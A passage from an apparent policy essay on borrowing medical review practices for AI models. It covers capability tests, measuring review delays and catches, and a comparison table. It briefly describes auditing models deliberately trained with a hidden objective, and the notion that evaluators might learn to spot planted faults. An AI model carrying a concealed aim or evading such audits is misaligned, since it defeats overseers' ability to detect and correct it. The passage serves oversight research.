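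By November 2024 the program had reviewed more than 160 proposals worth $67 million. It shows that reviewers can point out new risks quickly, without much resentment, while a project is still easy to change, but it doesn't show how much harm they prevent. AI companies could copy the timing by requiring a similar review before a team gets the computing power for a large training run. But Stanford's reviewers are professors who don't profit when a project goes ahead, whereas a company's own staff usually do.

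### Reviewing without validated tests

The strongest objection to borrowing from medicine is that AI reviewers have nothing like a drug trial. The AI Now Institute notes that regulators can judge a drug against an agreed end point, such as survival, while makers of general-purpose AI seldom make claims specific enough to test. Carpenter and Ezell identify the same problem. Without good tests, a reviewer might approve whatever looks familiar, or keep asking for more evidence because no result would be enough.

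One reply is that medicine didn't begin with good tests either. Regulators spent decades reviewing drugs for safety before they settled what counted as a convincing trial, and ethics boards still have no validated measure of their performance. This is only partly reassuring, since AI review may also run for decades without anyone knowing whether it works.

Several of the features of medical gatekeeping worth copying don't require anyone to predict how a model will behave. Staged release, incident reports and monitoring all help people notice harm and respond to it. Containment rules for dangerous tests don't require a precise forecast either.

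Even imperfect tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability. If testers get a model to write a working cyberattack, it clearly has that ability. If they fail, the model may still have it, and someone with more time may find it. Current tests can therefore justify a pause more easily than a declaration that a model is safe. A reviewer should publish what the testers tried and for how long, instead of announcing only that the model passed.

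None of this fully answers the objection for the worst harms. Monitoring can't help if the first failure is a catastrophe, and nobody can check a test for such a failure against experience. Reviewers would have to set limits for these harms by judgment, and they should say so openly.

### How to tell whether review works

A new AI review body could avoid medicine's mistake by measuring its harms and benefits from the start. Boston University already measures part of this for its ethics boards. In mid-2026, studies that went to a full board spent a median of 21 days with the board and one day with the researchers. An AI reviewer could likewise publish how long each model's review spent with the reviewer and with the developer. It should also estimate how much earlier the model would have been released without the review, because developers often continue their own tests during the wait.

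To measure benefits, the reviewer could record each problem it finds, how serious the problem is, whether the developer already knew about it, and what changed as a result. Researchers have planned a similar study of "catches" by ethics boards. An outside panel should rate how serious the problems are, since reviewers have an interest in making them sound serious.

The best check on reviewers would be to plant known flaws and see whether they find them. GAO tried this on only three ethics boards. AI researchers can do it more easily by training a model to have a hidden fault and giving it to testers who don't know what the fault is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), and three of four teams found the hidden aim. The fourth team could use the model but couldn't see its internal workings or training data.

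A government could test every evaluator it relies on by giving it models with planted faults. If an evaluator found the fault in 40 of 50 models, its true success rate would probably be between 66% and 90%. We would learn far more from this test than from inspecting the evaluator's minutes, which is roughly how federal officials judge ethics boards. The planted faults would have to resemble real ones, and evaluators might learn to recognize the kinds examiners tend to use.

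Randomized trials like those Resnik proposed for ethics boards could show whether minor updates that get a full review cause fewer problems than those that get a light one. For the most dangerous models, the reviewer could instead watch what happens when another company releases a similar model without restrictions. If nothing bad follows, the reviewer's delay may have been a mistake, though one harmless release wouldn't prove it.

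The reviewer also needs a duty to care about both letting harmful models through and delaying harmless ones. Alastair Denniston, who chairs the British commission, says that in normal life people don't try to live in "absolute safety" (Denniston, in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare*). A law could require the reviewer to report each year on the harmful models it let through and the harmless ones it delayed too long. Developers would supply plenty of evidence about the delays, so the reviewer would need money to investigate the harmful models itself.

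### The features compared

| Feature of medical review | Copy it? | AI version | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review scaled to risk | Yes | Light checks for small updates | Developers understate the risk |
| Staged exposure | Yes | Provisional licenses that expire | Early users differ from later ones |
| Pauses with exit conditions | Yes | Written orders that lapse unless renewed | A fix too narrow to help |
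| Deadlines and staff | Yes | A time limit with money for testers | Rushed decisions |
| Published reasons | Yes | Test results without attack details | Lost trade secrets |
| Incident reports | Yes | Leniency for prompt reports | Companies hide problems |
| Monitoring after release | Yes | Checks on real use and approved plans for changes | Nobody can monitor downloaded copies |
| Outside experts without a stake | Yes | Evaluators chosen by the government | Too few qualified people |
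| Reviewers paid by their clients | Only with changes | Fees go into a common fund | Evaluators depend on a few developers |
| Boards inside the institution | As an addition | Power to stop dangerous tests | Management ignores the board |
| The same review many times | No | Shared results, with different tests where useful | Nobody takes charge after release |
| Enforcement of paperwork | No | Planted flaws | Evaluators learn to spot the plants |
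| No outside appeal | No | A fast appeal while the pause continues | Long court fights |
| A duty to avoid only one error | No | A yearly account of both errors | Companies exaggerate the cost of delay |
| No measurement of results | No | Published delays and graded catches | Reviewers inflate their catches |
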